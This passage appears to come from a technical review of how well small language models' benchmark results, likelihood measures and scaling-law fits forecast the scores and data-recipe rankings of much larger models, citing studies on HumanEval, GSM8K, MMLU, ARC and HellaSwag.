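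Heineman and colleagues state in an appendix that they don't allow ties, but they don't say how they break them. Another table in the same paper lists pass@1 as 80.0% on HumanEval and 76.0% on MBPP, and they don't explain why these figures are higher. The bits-per-byte results in the two tables match on every programming and mathematics test, so both tables probably use the same models and differ in how ties are handled.

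Arbitrary tie-breaking alone is unlikely to produce such high figures. If the 25 recipes were ranked at random, decision accuracy would average 50% with a standard deviation of about 7 points, and 74.3% is more than three standard deviations above that. But if the software breaks ties alphabetically, for example, related recipes stay together, and decision accuracy could be far from 50% for reasons unrelated to the models.

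Results on stricter tests support the idea that scores near zero are the problem. HumanEval+ adds about 764 tests to each HumanEval problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), so fewer faulty programs pass. Heineman and colleagues report that decision accuracy for pass@1 is 66.0% on HumanEval+ and 74.3% on HumanEval. With bits-per-byte, decision accuracy is nearly the same on both, at 96.3% on HumanEval+ and 95.7% on HumanEval.

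### Why mathematics is different

Magnusson and colleagues also tried likelihood on two mathematics tests, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and Minerva MATH (competition problems). Models write out a solution, but only the final answer counts. Small models fail at these tests much as they fail at programming, and both tests come with reference solutions. But likelihood in small models was barely better than chance at predicting how the 1B models ranked by accuracy.

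Likelihood did work when it was the target as well. Small models then put more than 80% of pairs in the same order as the 1B models. Heineman and colleagues found the same contrast with 150M models:

| Test | Accuracy at both sizes | Bits-per-byte at both sizes |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |

Some recipes clearly make mathematical solutions more likely than others do, and this ranking of recipes persists as models grow. But the ranking isn't linked to the number of problems that the 1B models solve.

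One possible reason is that the 1B models solve so few problems that chance determines their ranking. The noise figures partly support this. For DataDecide's 1B models, the signal-to-noise ratio of ordinary accuracy is 1.2 on GSM8K and 1.9 on Minerva MATH, compared with 6.1 for pass@1 on HumanEval. But the ratio for MBPP is only 2.0, almost the same as for Minerva MATH, and likelihood does predict pass rates on MBPP. So noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless the ratio is too crude to capture the difference because it depends on the best and worst recipes.

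Another reason may be that a larger share of the reference solution's tokens affects whether it is correct when the solution is a program than when it answers a word problem. In a solution to a word problem, most of the tokens are ordinary prose, and only a few contain the result of a calculation. Training on many worked examples can make that prose much more likely without teaching the model to calculate. This explanation is plausible but untested.

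The probability a model assigns to reference solutions can predict its success on mathematics problems in other conditions. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that for Pythia models on GSM8K and MATH, the collection behind Minerva MATH, this probability tracked the pass rate closely, with less scatter than training compute did. The largest model took 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about 30 times as much as DataDecide's 1B models, and the researchers measured pass rates for up to 10,000 attempts per problem. All the models were trained on the same text, so differences in writing style between training recipes couldn't affect the results.

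Researchers could test which explanation is right by having DataDecide's 1B models attempt each GSM8K problem thousands of times, which would measure even very low pass rates accurately. If those pass rates ranked the recipes in the order that likelihood predicts, the noise explanation would be right. If not, likelihood is measuring something other than the ability to solve the problems.

For now, a developer who uses likelihood as the target for mathematics has to assume that likelihood will matter for a larger model's accuracy. That assumption may be reasonable when the final model is hundreds of times larger than the 1B models, whose accuracy is not very informative anyway. Magnusson and colleagues do not settle whether replacing accuracy with likelihood as the target is justified.

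### One reference program among many

One objection to likelihood is that a problem has many correct solutions. The HumanEval function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions can be written as a single line or a five-line loop, with any variable names. A model that always writes a correct loop could assign a tiny probability to a one-line reference solution. Programming benchmarks therefore run the code. *Protocode* (2025), for example, prefers pass@k to scores that compare a program's text with a reference, because such scores capture only surface similarity.

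The probability that a single attempt succeeds is the sum of the probabilities of all the correct programs, and the reference is just one of them:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{\text{correct programs } s} P(s), \qquad P(\text{reference}) = r \times P(\text{pass})$$

Here r is the reference's share of the total. If r is the same for every recipe, ranking by P(reference) gives the same order as ranking by P(pass), even when r is low. But the two orders can differ when r varies between recipes. Suppose a model trained on recipe A solves a problem 4% of the time, and the reference accounts for 1% of its successes. The reference then has a probability of 0.04%. If a model trained on recipe B solves the problem 2% of the time but the reference accounts for 5% of its successes, the reference has a probability of 0.1%. Ranking by P(reference) would favor B, even though it solves the problem half as often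 as A.

The 80% decision accuracy in DataDecide suggests that such reversals aren't common enough to ruin the ranking. The Pythia results suggest the same for mathematics, within one family of models. Evaluations usually put three solved examples before each programming problem, which probably helps by showing the model the expected style and making r more similar across recipes.

Nobody has a good explanation for why the likelihood of a reference solution predicts coding performance so well. Schaeffer and colleagues find it surprising that one arbitrary solution can serve as a good predictor, since the number of valid solutions probably grows exponentially with length. They also ask whether the relationship would hold under heavy optimization. A developer who tried hundreds of training recipes and kept the one with the highest reference likelihood might pick the one whose text looks most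 like the benchmark's solutions. In the extreme case, the training data would contain copies of those solutions, which raise the likelihood without improving the model's programming in general.

The likelihood of code is much safer for comparing recipes under one training method than for comparing training methods. Most language models learn by predicting the next token, but some learn to predict several tokens or bytes at once. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that these models often write better code than next-token models but have worse bits-per-byte, probably because they no longer train purely for next-token likelihood. The paper also finds this pattern in models trained partly on compressed text, and relies on pass rates for its main results. It measured bits-per-byte on a large sample of code other than benchmark solutions, so its evidence about those solutions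 is indirect.

### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4's score

Pass rates themselves can be predictable once the small models solve some problems. The best-known example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes a HumanEval forecast from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI recorded the forecast before GPT-4 had finished training. The formula was

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\log \text{pass rate}(C)\big] = a\,C^{-b}$$

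where C is training compute, a and b are positive constants, and the average runs over a set P of problems. OpenAI took the logarithm of each problem's pass rate before averaging, which keeps progress at very low pass rates visible.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, however, so the formula only works if every model in the fit solves every problem in the set at least once. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The graph in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* covers the 23 problems in the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, forecasts for the other groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

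This is a weaker result than forecasting GPT-4's HumanEval score of 67.0%, because an average of logarithms doesn't determine the ordinary pass rate. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 3%. Another model that solved both problems 3% of the time would get the same value from OpenAI's formula. OpenAI also left out the hardest problems, where small models' results are least informative.

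OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's private code from even smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Forecasting the pass rate required models trained with ten times as much compute as those, which fits the general pattern that likelihood is informative at model sizes where pass rates are still too low to measure.

### More attempts and more compute

GPT-4's forecast used single-attempt pass rates. Allowing more attempts gives a developer another way to raise scores from small models above zero, and Schaeffer and colleagues studied how this affects forecasts. For each number of attempts k, they fitted

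$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = E_0(k) + \frac{C_0(k)}{C^{\alpha(k)}}$$

to Pythia models' results on 128 GSM8K problems. The term E₀ sets a limit that more compute can't overcome. With one attempt, it was about 2, which corresponds to a maximum pass rate of e^−2, or 14%. With 100 attempts, it was about zero, so the limit disappeared. The exponent α also rose from 0.12 to 0.38 between one attempt and 10,000, which means that pass@k improves faster with compute when k is large. The 14% limit describes the Pythia models and their training data, not GSM8K itself, on which GPT-4 scored 92%.

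To test forecasts, the team fitted the formula only to models trained with less compute and predicted the result for the model trained with the most. With k at 1 or 100, forecasts became reliable when the fit included models with at least a hundredth of the target's compute. The remaining error in −log(pass@k) was about 10%. For a true pass rate of 5%, that error would put the forecast between 3.7% and 6.7%. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models within a factor of about 30 of the target's compute, and the errors were larger. More attempts therefore make low pass rates measurable, but not necessarily easier to forecast.

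Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts pass@k from the probability of the reference solutions. On GSM8K, its constants hardly changed even when they fitted it only to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. On MATH, the constants were stable only down to about a hundredth of the target's compute. The formula's forecasts were about as accurate as forecasts from compute, but slightly worse for large k. The formula needs the probability that the large model itself assigns to the reference solutions, so a developer who hasn't trained that model yet would have to forecast that probability too.

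For code, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, combined compute and attempts in a single formula. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and plotted HumanEval pass rates against the number of attempts. On logarithmic axes, −log(pass@k) fell along a nearly straight line as k increased, and the line was steeper for models with more training compute. Writing Q for pass@k, they proposed

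$$\log(-\log Q) = \log A + \alpha \log C + \beta \log k + \delta \log C \log k$$

The last term makes the benefit of extra attempts depend on compute. Without it, ten times as many attempts would shrink −log Q by the same factor for every model.

Codex, for example, scored 28.8% on HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Its −log Q therefore fell from 1.24 to 0.35, a factor of about 1.9 for each tenfold increase in attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard for Codex, ten attempts would have been enough to solve 97% of them. Pass@k rises much more slowly in practice because the model solves the easy problems in the first few attempts, and the problems that remain are ones it rarely solves.

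Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with less than 6 × 10^21 FLOP and at most 32 attempts, and tested it on the remaining results. The average error was 2.8 percentage points, or 7.9% of the actual pass rate, compared with 1.1 points on the results used for fitting. An error of 2.8 points is small for a test with 164 problems. But the held-out results also include small models with many attempts and large models with few, so the average doesn't show how accurate the formula is for large models with many attempts.

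The forecasts also depend on the training data, which was 15% code in the main experiments. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series of models only on C4's web text, the models scored no better than chance on programming and mathematics, even at 6 × 10^21 FLOP, more than eight times the compute of DataDecide's 1B models. A recipe with almost no code can therefore leave pass rates at zero well beyond the sizes at which developers usually compare recipes.

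## How closely can a large model's score be forecast?

Researchers have forecast a 7B model's accuracy on MMLU and HellaSwag to within about a point, using small models that took a few percent as much compute to train. The same method missed by 8 to 10 points on the two parts of ARC, even though small models' ARC accuracy is better for ranking data recipes than their HellaSwag accuracy. Other methods forecast ARC much more closely, so the errors come more from the method than from the test. Pass rates on programming tests are harder to predict. One forecast of a 13B model's MBPP score was off by almost a quarter of the real value.

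### From size to loss to accuracy

Bhagia and colleagues forecast a score in two steps. They first predict the large model's loss on a benchmark, in bits-per-byte, and then convert it into cloze-format accuracy with the same kind of S-shaped curve as in DataDecide's scaling laws. The loss formula treats parameters and training tokens separately:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

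The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as it trains on more text, while neither can lower the floor E.

To fit the five constants in this formula and the four in the accuracy curve, the team trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on the same data mixture as the small models. The 7B model was trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the 13B model on 5 trillion. The sixteen small models took less than 1% of the compute of the two targets combined.

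The loss formula is fitted to the final checkpoints of the sixteen models. The accuracy curve is fitted to about 1,400 checkpoints from throughout training, because the relationship between loss and accuracy was roughly the same for every model size. The forecast extrapolates from small runs, the largest of which took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, to two targets that took roughly 80 and 200 times as much.

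For MMLU, the fitted formulas are

$$L = \frac{38.07}{N^{0.23}} + \frac{100.09}{D^{0.24}} + 0.45, \qquad \text{Acc} = 1 - \frac{0.74}{1 + e^{-4.83(L-0.62)}}$$

For 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion tokens, the three parts of the loss are about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.45, which add up to 0.75 bits-per-byte. The curve converts that loss to an accuracy of about 51%. The 7B model actually scored about 49%, and the team's own forecast, made with unrounded constants, was off by 0.6 points. Rounding the exponents to two decimal places is enough to change the forecast by a couple of points.

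The table gives the errors for the four multiple-choice tests. The middle columns show each step's error for the 7B model when the steps were tested separately, as a percentage of the true value.

| Benchmark | Error in the loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Full forecast, 7B | Full forecast, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
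| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 8.0 points | 10.0 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 10.4 points | 11.1 points |

The HellaSwag result is impressive because the score had to rise so far, from about 64% for the largest of the small models to about 82% for the 7B model. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose from about 40% to 62%, but the forecast was 51%, only half of the gain. Part of the shortfall came from the accuracy curve, which would have predicted about 57% even from the 7B model's true loss. The rest came from the loss forecast, which was too high and lowered the accuracy forecast by another 6 points.

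The final error can be small even when the individual steps are less accurate. On BoolQ, the loss forecast for the 7B model was off by 11.4% and the accuracy curve by 4.3%, but the two errors largely canceled, so the full forecast was off by only 1.8%. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ out of their main results because its scores are noisy.

They also used the same sixteen models to forecast the scores of a 32B model trained on 6 trillion tokens, which took over 200 times as much compute as the small models combined (they used 0.45% of its total). The errors grew, but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA. Using fewer small runs had a larger effect. When the team cut them to 0.1% of the 7B model's compute, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12% of the score. For a fixed budget, adding larger models helped more than training the smaller ones for longer.

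### Why ARC is easier to rank than to forecast

In DataDecide, ranking pairs of recipes by the accuracy of 150M models gives the correct order for 93% of pairs on ARC-Easy, 83% on ARC-Challenge and 74% on HellaSwag. Forecasts of a large model's score are most accurate on HellaSwag, followed by ARC-Challenge and then ARC-Easy. Both the rankings and the forecasts work well on MMLU.

Ranking works best when recipes get clearly different scores. A forecast concerns a single recipe, so it can be accurate even if other recipes would score the same, but it needs a score that changes smoothly and predictably as models grow, as HellaSwag's does. SocialIQA is the extreme case. In Heineman and colleagues' results, the forecast of a 13B model's accuracy on it is off by just 0.4%, while 150M models rank only 55% of recipe pairs correctly.

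An error can also be small relative to a model's score but too large for choosing between training datasets. An error of 1.2 points is small next to a HellaSwag score of 82%, but it could easily hide the 1.5-point change in HellaSwag accuracy from the FineWeb-Edu filter. The same filter raised ARC-Easy accuracy by almost 10 points, so a developer can choose correctly there despite much larger errors.

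The ARC forecasts were too low for both the 7B and the 13B model. If the forecasts were too low by the same amount for every recipe, the recipes' ranking would not change, but nobody has shown this, since the sixteen small models all used the same data. Developers who rank recipes at a single small size avoid this problem because they don't extrapolate.

Noise is part of the reason the ARC forecasts failed. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss of their largest small model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation correlated strongly with the error of the accuracy step for the 7B model (r = 0.82). It was smallest on HellaSwag and about six times as large on ARC-Easy. However, the same model's ARC-Challenge accuracy fluctuated by only 0.4 points, while the forecast missed by 10. Noise that small can't explain the miss directly, but it could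 have distorted the fitted constants, and extrapolating 80-fold magnifies any error in them.

The constants for ARC look suspicious. On MMLU, the term for model size falls gradually, from about 0.31 bits-per-byte at 1.3 billion parameters to 0.21 at 7 billion. On ARC-Challenge, it falls from 0.045 to 0.012, which would mean that making the model larger brings almost no further benefit. The fit for ARC-Easy is worse. Its floor is 0.56 bits-per-byte, but the reported error implies a true loss of about 0.53 for the 7B model, so the formula could not have produced that value at any model size.

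Predicting loss from compute alone, instead of from parameters and tokens separately, reduced the error in the 7B model's predicted loss from 13.3% to 5.3% on ARC-Easy and from 7.0% to 2.4% on ARC-Challenge. It made the loss predictions for MMLU and HellaSwag less accurate.

The team also tried replacing the loss on the benchmark with other measures. The table shows how far the full forecast for the 7B model was off, in points:

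| Benchmark | Loss on the correct answers | Loss on general web text | Loss that includes wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 1.1 | 9.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 0.9 | 13.1 |

Using loss on web text from C4 makes the ARC forecasts as good as the MMLU ones, so ARC is not inherently hard to forecast. But a developer would have had to choose web-text loss for ARC and benchmark loss for HellaSwag before seeing the large model's scores, and the small models' results did not clearly show which would work. Bhagia and colleagues recommend benchmark loss as the safer general choice, partly because MMLU and HellaSwag have the most questions, so forecast errors on them are the least likely to be due to luck.

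The results for the loss that includes wrong answers are surprising, since accuracy depends on the wrong answers too. When its true value is known, this loss predicts accuracy slightly better on average than the loss on the correct answers. But its values lie very close together. On PIQA, accuracy rises from chance to 83% as the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.65, so a tiny error in forecasting the loss becomes a large error in accuracy.

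### Forecasting accuracy directly from compute

Every two-step forecast can go wrong twice, so it is natural to try going straight from training compute to accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues do this with a formula that has only two constants. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy Q so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}, \qquad -\log Q' = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

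Here C is training compute. With little compute, the right-hand side is large and Q′ is close to 0. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q′ approaches 1, tracing an S-shaped curve. Real scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag also speed up before they slow down, whereas a power law for accuracy itself would slow down throughout.

On ARC-Challenge, A is about 13,100 and α about 0.186, and guessing scores 21.5%. (The paper's table of constants appears to have the wrong column headings. Read as ln A and e^−α, its values match the reported scores.) The largest model has 17.6 billion parameters and took 3.77 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Using α = 0.1863, the calculation runs:

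$$-\log Q' = \frac{13{,}100}{(3.77 \times 10^{22})^{0.1863}} \approx 0.815, \qquad Q' \approx 0.443, \qquad Q \approx 0.215 + 0.785 \times 0.443 \approx 0.56$$

The formula therefore gives an accuracy of 56%. With a tenth of the compute, it gives 44%.

These constants come from a fit to all the runs. To test real forecasts, the team fitted the formula only to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of the larger ones. They also tried a version with an additional constant that lets accuracy level off below 100%. The average errors were:

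| Benchmark | Accuracy can reach 100% | With a fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |
| HumanEval | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |
| GSM8K | 5.6 points | 6.4 points |

In this study, the order of ARC and HellaSwag is reversed. ARC-Challenge is the easiest of the five tests to forecast, and HellaSwag is harder than both parts of ARC unless the formula has a ceiling. The fitted ceiling for HellaSwag is 91%, which is probably below the test's true limit, since people scored 95.6%, but including it corrects the forecast. A fitted ceiling can also be badly wrong when the small models score far below it. For WinoGrande, the fit gives an implausible 78%. Krajewski and colleagues don't report forecasts for MMLU or MBPP.

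The team treats this formula only as a description that works on the twelve tests they tried, because nobody has derived it from how models learn and it may not fit every test. A benchmark score averages many questions, each with its own curve, so the overall shape depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. The score on a test with two very different groups of questions could rise in two separate stages, and no single S-shaped curve would fit it.

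A more flexible formula with six constants, which allows the curve to bend once, did better on HellaSwag, with an error of 1.7 points, but worse on ARC-Easy, with an error of 5.6. Its average error over all twelve tests was 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the formula with two constants.

### Why one direct forecast failed and another worked

Bhagia and colleagues had tried a direct forecast too, and its average error was more than 30 points. They merged their two formulas into one with seven constants:

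$$\text{Acc}(N,D) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-(A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta} + E)}} + b$$

This formula can produce the same curves as the two-step method, so the failure must come from the fitting. Without predicting loss first, the team could no longer use the 1,400 intermediate checkpoints and had only the sixteen final models, which are very few for fitting seven constants. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted formula gave the same accuracy for models of every size. HellaSwag was again among the easiest tests to forecast.

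Krajewski's team made forecasting easier in three ways. In their main experiments, every model had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so compute alone determined model size and the amount of data. They fixed the curve's lower limit at chance and its upper limit at 100% instead of estimating these limits from small models that had reached neither. They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, where random variation hides the trend.

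The constant ratio of tokens to parameters matters less than it might seem. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a version for varying ratios:

$$-\log Q' = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The formula has four constants, and its average error on runs left out of the fit was 1.8 points. Those runs included all the models trained on 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study. The study covers 130 training runs, compared with sixteen in the earlier attempt. Using few constants and many runs seems to be important.

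The forecasts also extrapolated much less far. The largest model took less than seven times as much compute as the largest run used for fitting, compared with 80 and 200 times for the two OLMo 2 models. The listed runs with 20 tokens per parameter and no more than 6 × 10^21 FLOP took about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP in total, nearly as much as the largest model. A developer who had already used that much compute would gain little from the forecast, unless the runs also served other purposes.

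This makes it hard to say which approach is better. Krajewski and colleagues applied both to their own runs and found an average error of 1.5 points for the direct formula and 4.7 for a two-step forecast with an S-shaped accuracy curve. They attribute the difference to errors that build up from one step to the next. The direct formula also stayed reliable when fitted to smaller runs, while the two-step forecasts needed larger ones. But their two-step version predicts loss from compute, and none of their tests involves an 80-fold jump. No one has yet fitted the two-constant formula to the sixteen small OLMo models, which would be a fair comparison and take little compute.

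For programming, leaving out low scores also limits how small the models can be. According to the formula for HumanEval, a model needs about 3 × 10^19 FLOP to reach a pass rate of 5%, even when 15% of its training data is code. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is a model with half a billion parameters, so smaller models can't be used in the forecast. On GSM8K, reaching 5% takes nearly ten times as much compute, which leaves fewer runs to fit and may partly explain the larger error.

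### Forecasting likelihood instead of the score

A developer can avoid the problem of near-zero scores by forecasting the large model's bits-per-byte and leaving out the conversion to accuracy or pass rate. Heineman and colleagues forecast both kinds of score for OLMo 2 13B, using small models of up to about a billion parameters and the two-step method. The errors below are percentages of the true value:

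| Benchmark | Ordinary score | Bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| HumanEval | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| MBPP | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% |

HellaSwag is again the easiest benchmark to forecast by ordinary score, and ARC-Challenge is much harder. This doesn't independently confirm the earlier result, because the small models come from the same project and the target is the same 13B model. In the last column, ARC-Easy has a slightly lower error than HellaSwag, whereas the original two-step study's forecast of the 13B model's loss on ARC-Easy was off by 16%. The quantity being predicted is nearly the same, so such a large change in error suggests that details of the fit caused the earlier failure.

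The improvement on MBPP is large, but a developer who wants a pass rate still has to convert the forecast into one. Small models that solve almost no problems also provide few points for fitting a curve.

A 1% error in bits-per-byte isn't equivalent to a 1% error in accuracy either. On the ARC-Challenge curve fitted for OLMo 2, a 1% error in the loss changes the forecast accuracy by about 0.8 points, which is 1.4% of the 7B model's score. On a test with a steeper curve, the same error would change the forecast more. The last column therefore looks somewhat better than it would if every figure were converted into accuracy.

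Switching to bits-per-byte hardly improves the forecast for HumanEval and makes some other forecasts much worse. The error rises from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy, a test made of quiz-show clues. Both have very short answers, so a small change in the probability a model assigns to an answer's opening words may greatly change the likelihood of the whole answer, though this explanation is a guess. Bits-per-byte had the lower error on 73% of the 30 benchmarks.

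Even a perfect formula would be slightly off, because the large model's score fluctuates between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues measured this noise over the last 30 checkpoints of the 13B model. Noisier benchmarks tended to have larger forecast errors (R = 0.65), though noise accounted for only about 43% of the variation in error between benchmarks. They suggest treating the noise as a limit on how much credit a forecast deserves. If a score fluctuates by 2% between checkpoints, a forecast that lands within 0.5% was partly lucky.

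### Forecasting from the start of the large run

Once the large model is in training, its own early scores predict its final score better than any small model's scores do. For MMLU in the letter format, they may be the only guide, since small models score at chance. Bhagia and colleagues saw letter-format accuracy jump after about 70,000 training steps in OLMo 2 7B and about 20,000 in OLMo 2 13B. In each model, the jump came at almost the same point for every test, and accuracy rose steadily afterward.

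No S-shaped curve fitted the whole of training, so the team fitted one only to checkpoints from the steady phase and combined it with the loss formula from the small models. The forecasts of final MMLU accuracy were off by 0.3 points for the 7B model and 0.4 for the 13B model.

The forecasts took a lot of compute because the team needed checkpoints from the first half of the 7B model's training and the first quarter of the 13B model's. The two models also followed different curves, so the curve from one would not have worked for the other. The 7B result was partly luck. Given the true loss, the accuracy curve was off by 3.0% of the score, more than the full forecast was, so the errors in the two steps must have partly canceled. Still, a forecast halfway through an expensive run could help a developer decide whether to continue it.

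The neural network that Hu and colleagues used to compare pairs of runs also uses the first 20% of a run to forecast scores. Its inputs are the accuracy at each checkpoint so far, the amount of compute between checkpoints, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint assigns to 256,000 tokens of web text. They trained it on 144 DataDecide runs, which cover 24 recipes and six model sizes from 90 million to a billion parameters. The network has only 19.5 million parameters and makes a forecast in a few seconds on a laptop-class processor.

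Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped scaling laws that convert loss on web text into accuracy. The table gives the average errors in points for the tests relevant here. It also includes a baseline that always predicts the task's average score in the training runs, and a version of the network that is given only past accuracies.

| Benchmark | Average score | S-shaped law | Network, past accuracies only | Full network |
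|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

HellaSwag is again the easiest to forecast. Most of the improvement over the S-shaped law comes from using data on how accuracy has changed so far, and token probabilities add a smaller amount. MMLU is surprisingly hard to forecast, and the S-shaped law barely beats predicting the average score. This may be because the MMLU figure averages errors on separate subjects, many of which have only a hundred or so questions and therefore noisy scores. The total of 66 tasks fits this explanation, since it equals nine other tests plus MMLU's 57 subjects.

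These errors aren't directly comparable with those of the two-step forecasts. They are averages over all the later checkpoints, including those soon after the first 20%, which are easier to predict than the end of the run. The comparison with S-shaped laws is also less fair to those laws than it looks. They used the true future loss, but Hu and colleagues fitted one curve per task to runs on many different recipes, and recipes with the same loss on web text can have different accuracy. The two-step forecasts for OLMo 2 avoided this problem by using a separate curve for a single data mixture.

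The network forecast well even for models unlike those in its training data. The test runs included Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a 7B model with a partly different architecture. On these, the errors of the S-shaped laws were about four times as large as on DataDecide runs that differed only in random seed. The network had the lowest error in every group of test runs, and it could also forecast scores on tasks that were not in its training data.

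It also gives a range with each forecast, which few other methods do. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. The range can matter as much as the forecast when deciding whether to stop a run. If a run must reach 75% on HellaSwag and the forecast is 70%, that is a reason to stop only if the range excludes 75%.

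## When do results from small models fail to carry over?

Small-scale results are least reliable when developers judge data by its loss on general text, train the small models with poorly chosen settings, or care about abilities that only appear after further training. In the best-known evidence against small-scale prediction, scores on only 18 of 46 tests (39%) improved in a simple, predictable way as loss fell. That count concerns one kind of forecast, and other methods do better. Few studies have checked whether rankings of base models stay the same after further training, and their results are mixed.

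### Eighteen tests out of 46

The 46 tests come from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. As their title suggests, they are optimistic about forecasting, but the regular relationship they report is between loss and the error averaged over many tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the same data and looked at each test separately. They checked whether scores follow

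$$\text{score} = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

where L is the model's loss on a validation text, which is text kept out of training, and a, b and c are constants. If the formula holds, plotting the score against e^(cL) gives a straight line, which a developer can extend to larger models. They sorted the tests into six types:

| Type of curve | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable (18 tests) | It improves along the expected line |
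| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It stays low and then climbs steeply, in an S-shape |

The choice of validation text can also change which training data looks better. Developers need a shared validation text because losses on different training sets aren't comparable. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another large text collection, followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better because they reached higher HellaSwag scores even with a worse loss. This is probably because RedPajama includes code, which lowers its models' loss on code without helping them on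 HellaSwag.

On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, changing the validation text reversed the order of the pretraining datasets. RedPajama looked better when the validation text was C4, and C4 looked better when it was code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

Small differences in method can matter as much. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with 200 DataDecide checkpoints on the ten tests that both projects used, and singled out three. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. BoolQ showed a trend in Gadre's data but none in DataDecide. MMLU improved in both, but the curve's shape and the amount of scatter were very different. The ten tests also included HellaSwag and both parts of ARC, which the researchers didn't single out.

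The two projects differ in model architecture, prompts, answer format and, for CommonsenseQA, the number of options. The evaluation software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments also had a wrong answer key for SocialIQA, so the later paper left that test out of its analysis.

### How much the 39% proves

A different formula may make some of the 28 irregular tests predictable. The breakthrough group consists of tests whose scores fit an S-shaped curve better than the exponential one, and the two-step forecasts for OLMo 2 use S-shaped curves. A forecast still fails if all the small models are on the flat part of the curve, because their scores don't indicate when the rise will begin.

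Other tests may look irregular because of the models used or the number of questions. Lourie, Hu and Cho themselves say that BoolQ seems trendless in DataDecide because the models cover too narrow a range of losses. The 46 tests also include some from BIG-Bench, a large collection with many short tests. On a test with 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, which can easily hide a gradual improvement. Models that still score at chance also produce no trend, even if their loss changes.

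Some forecasts for popular tests have been more accurate. Krajewski and colleagues predict scores directly from compute, and their formula was off by an average of 2 points across twelve such tests. But these twelve are easier to predict than the 46, because larger models reliably do better on them.

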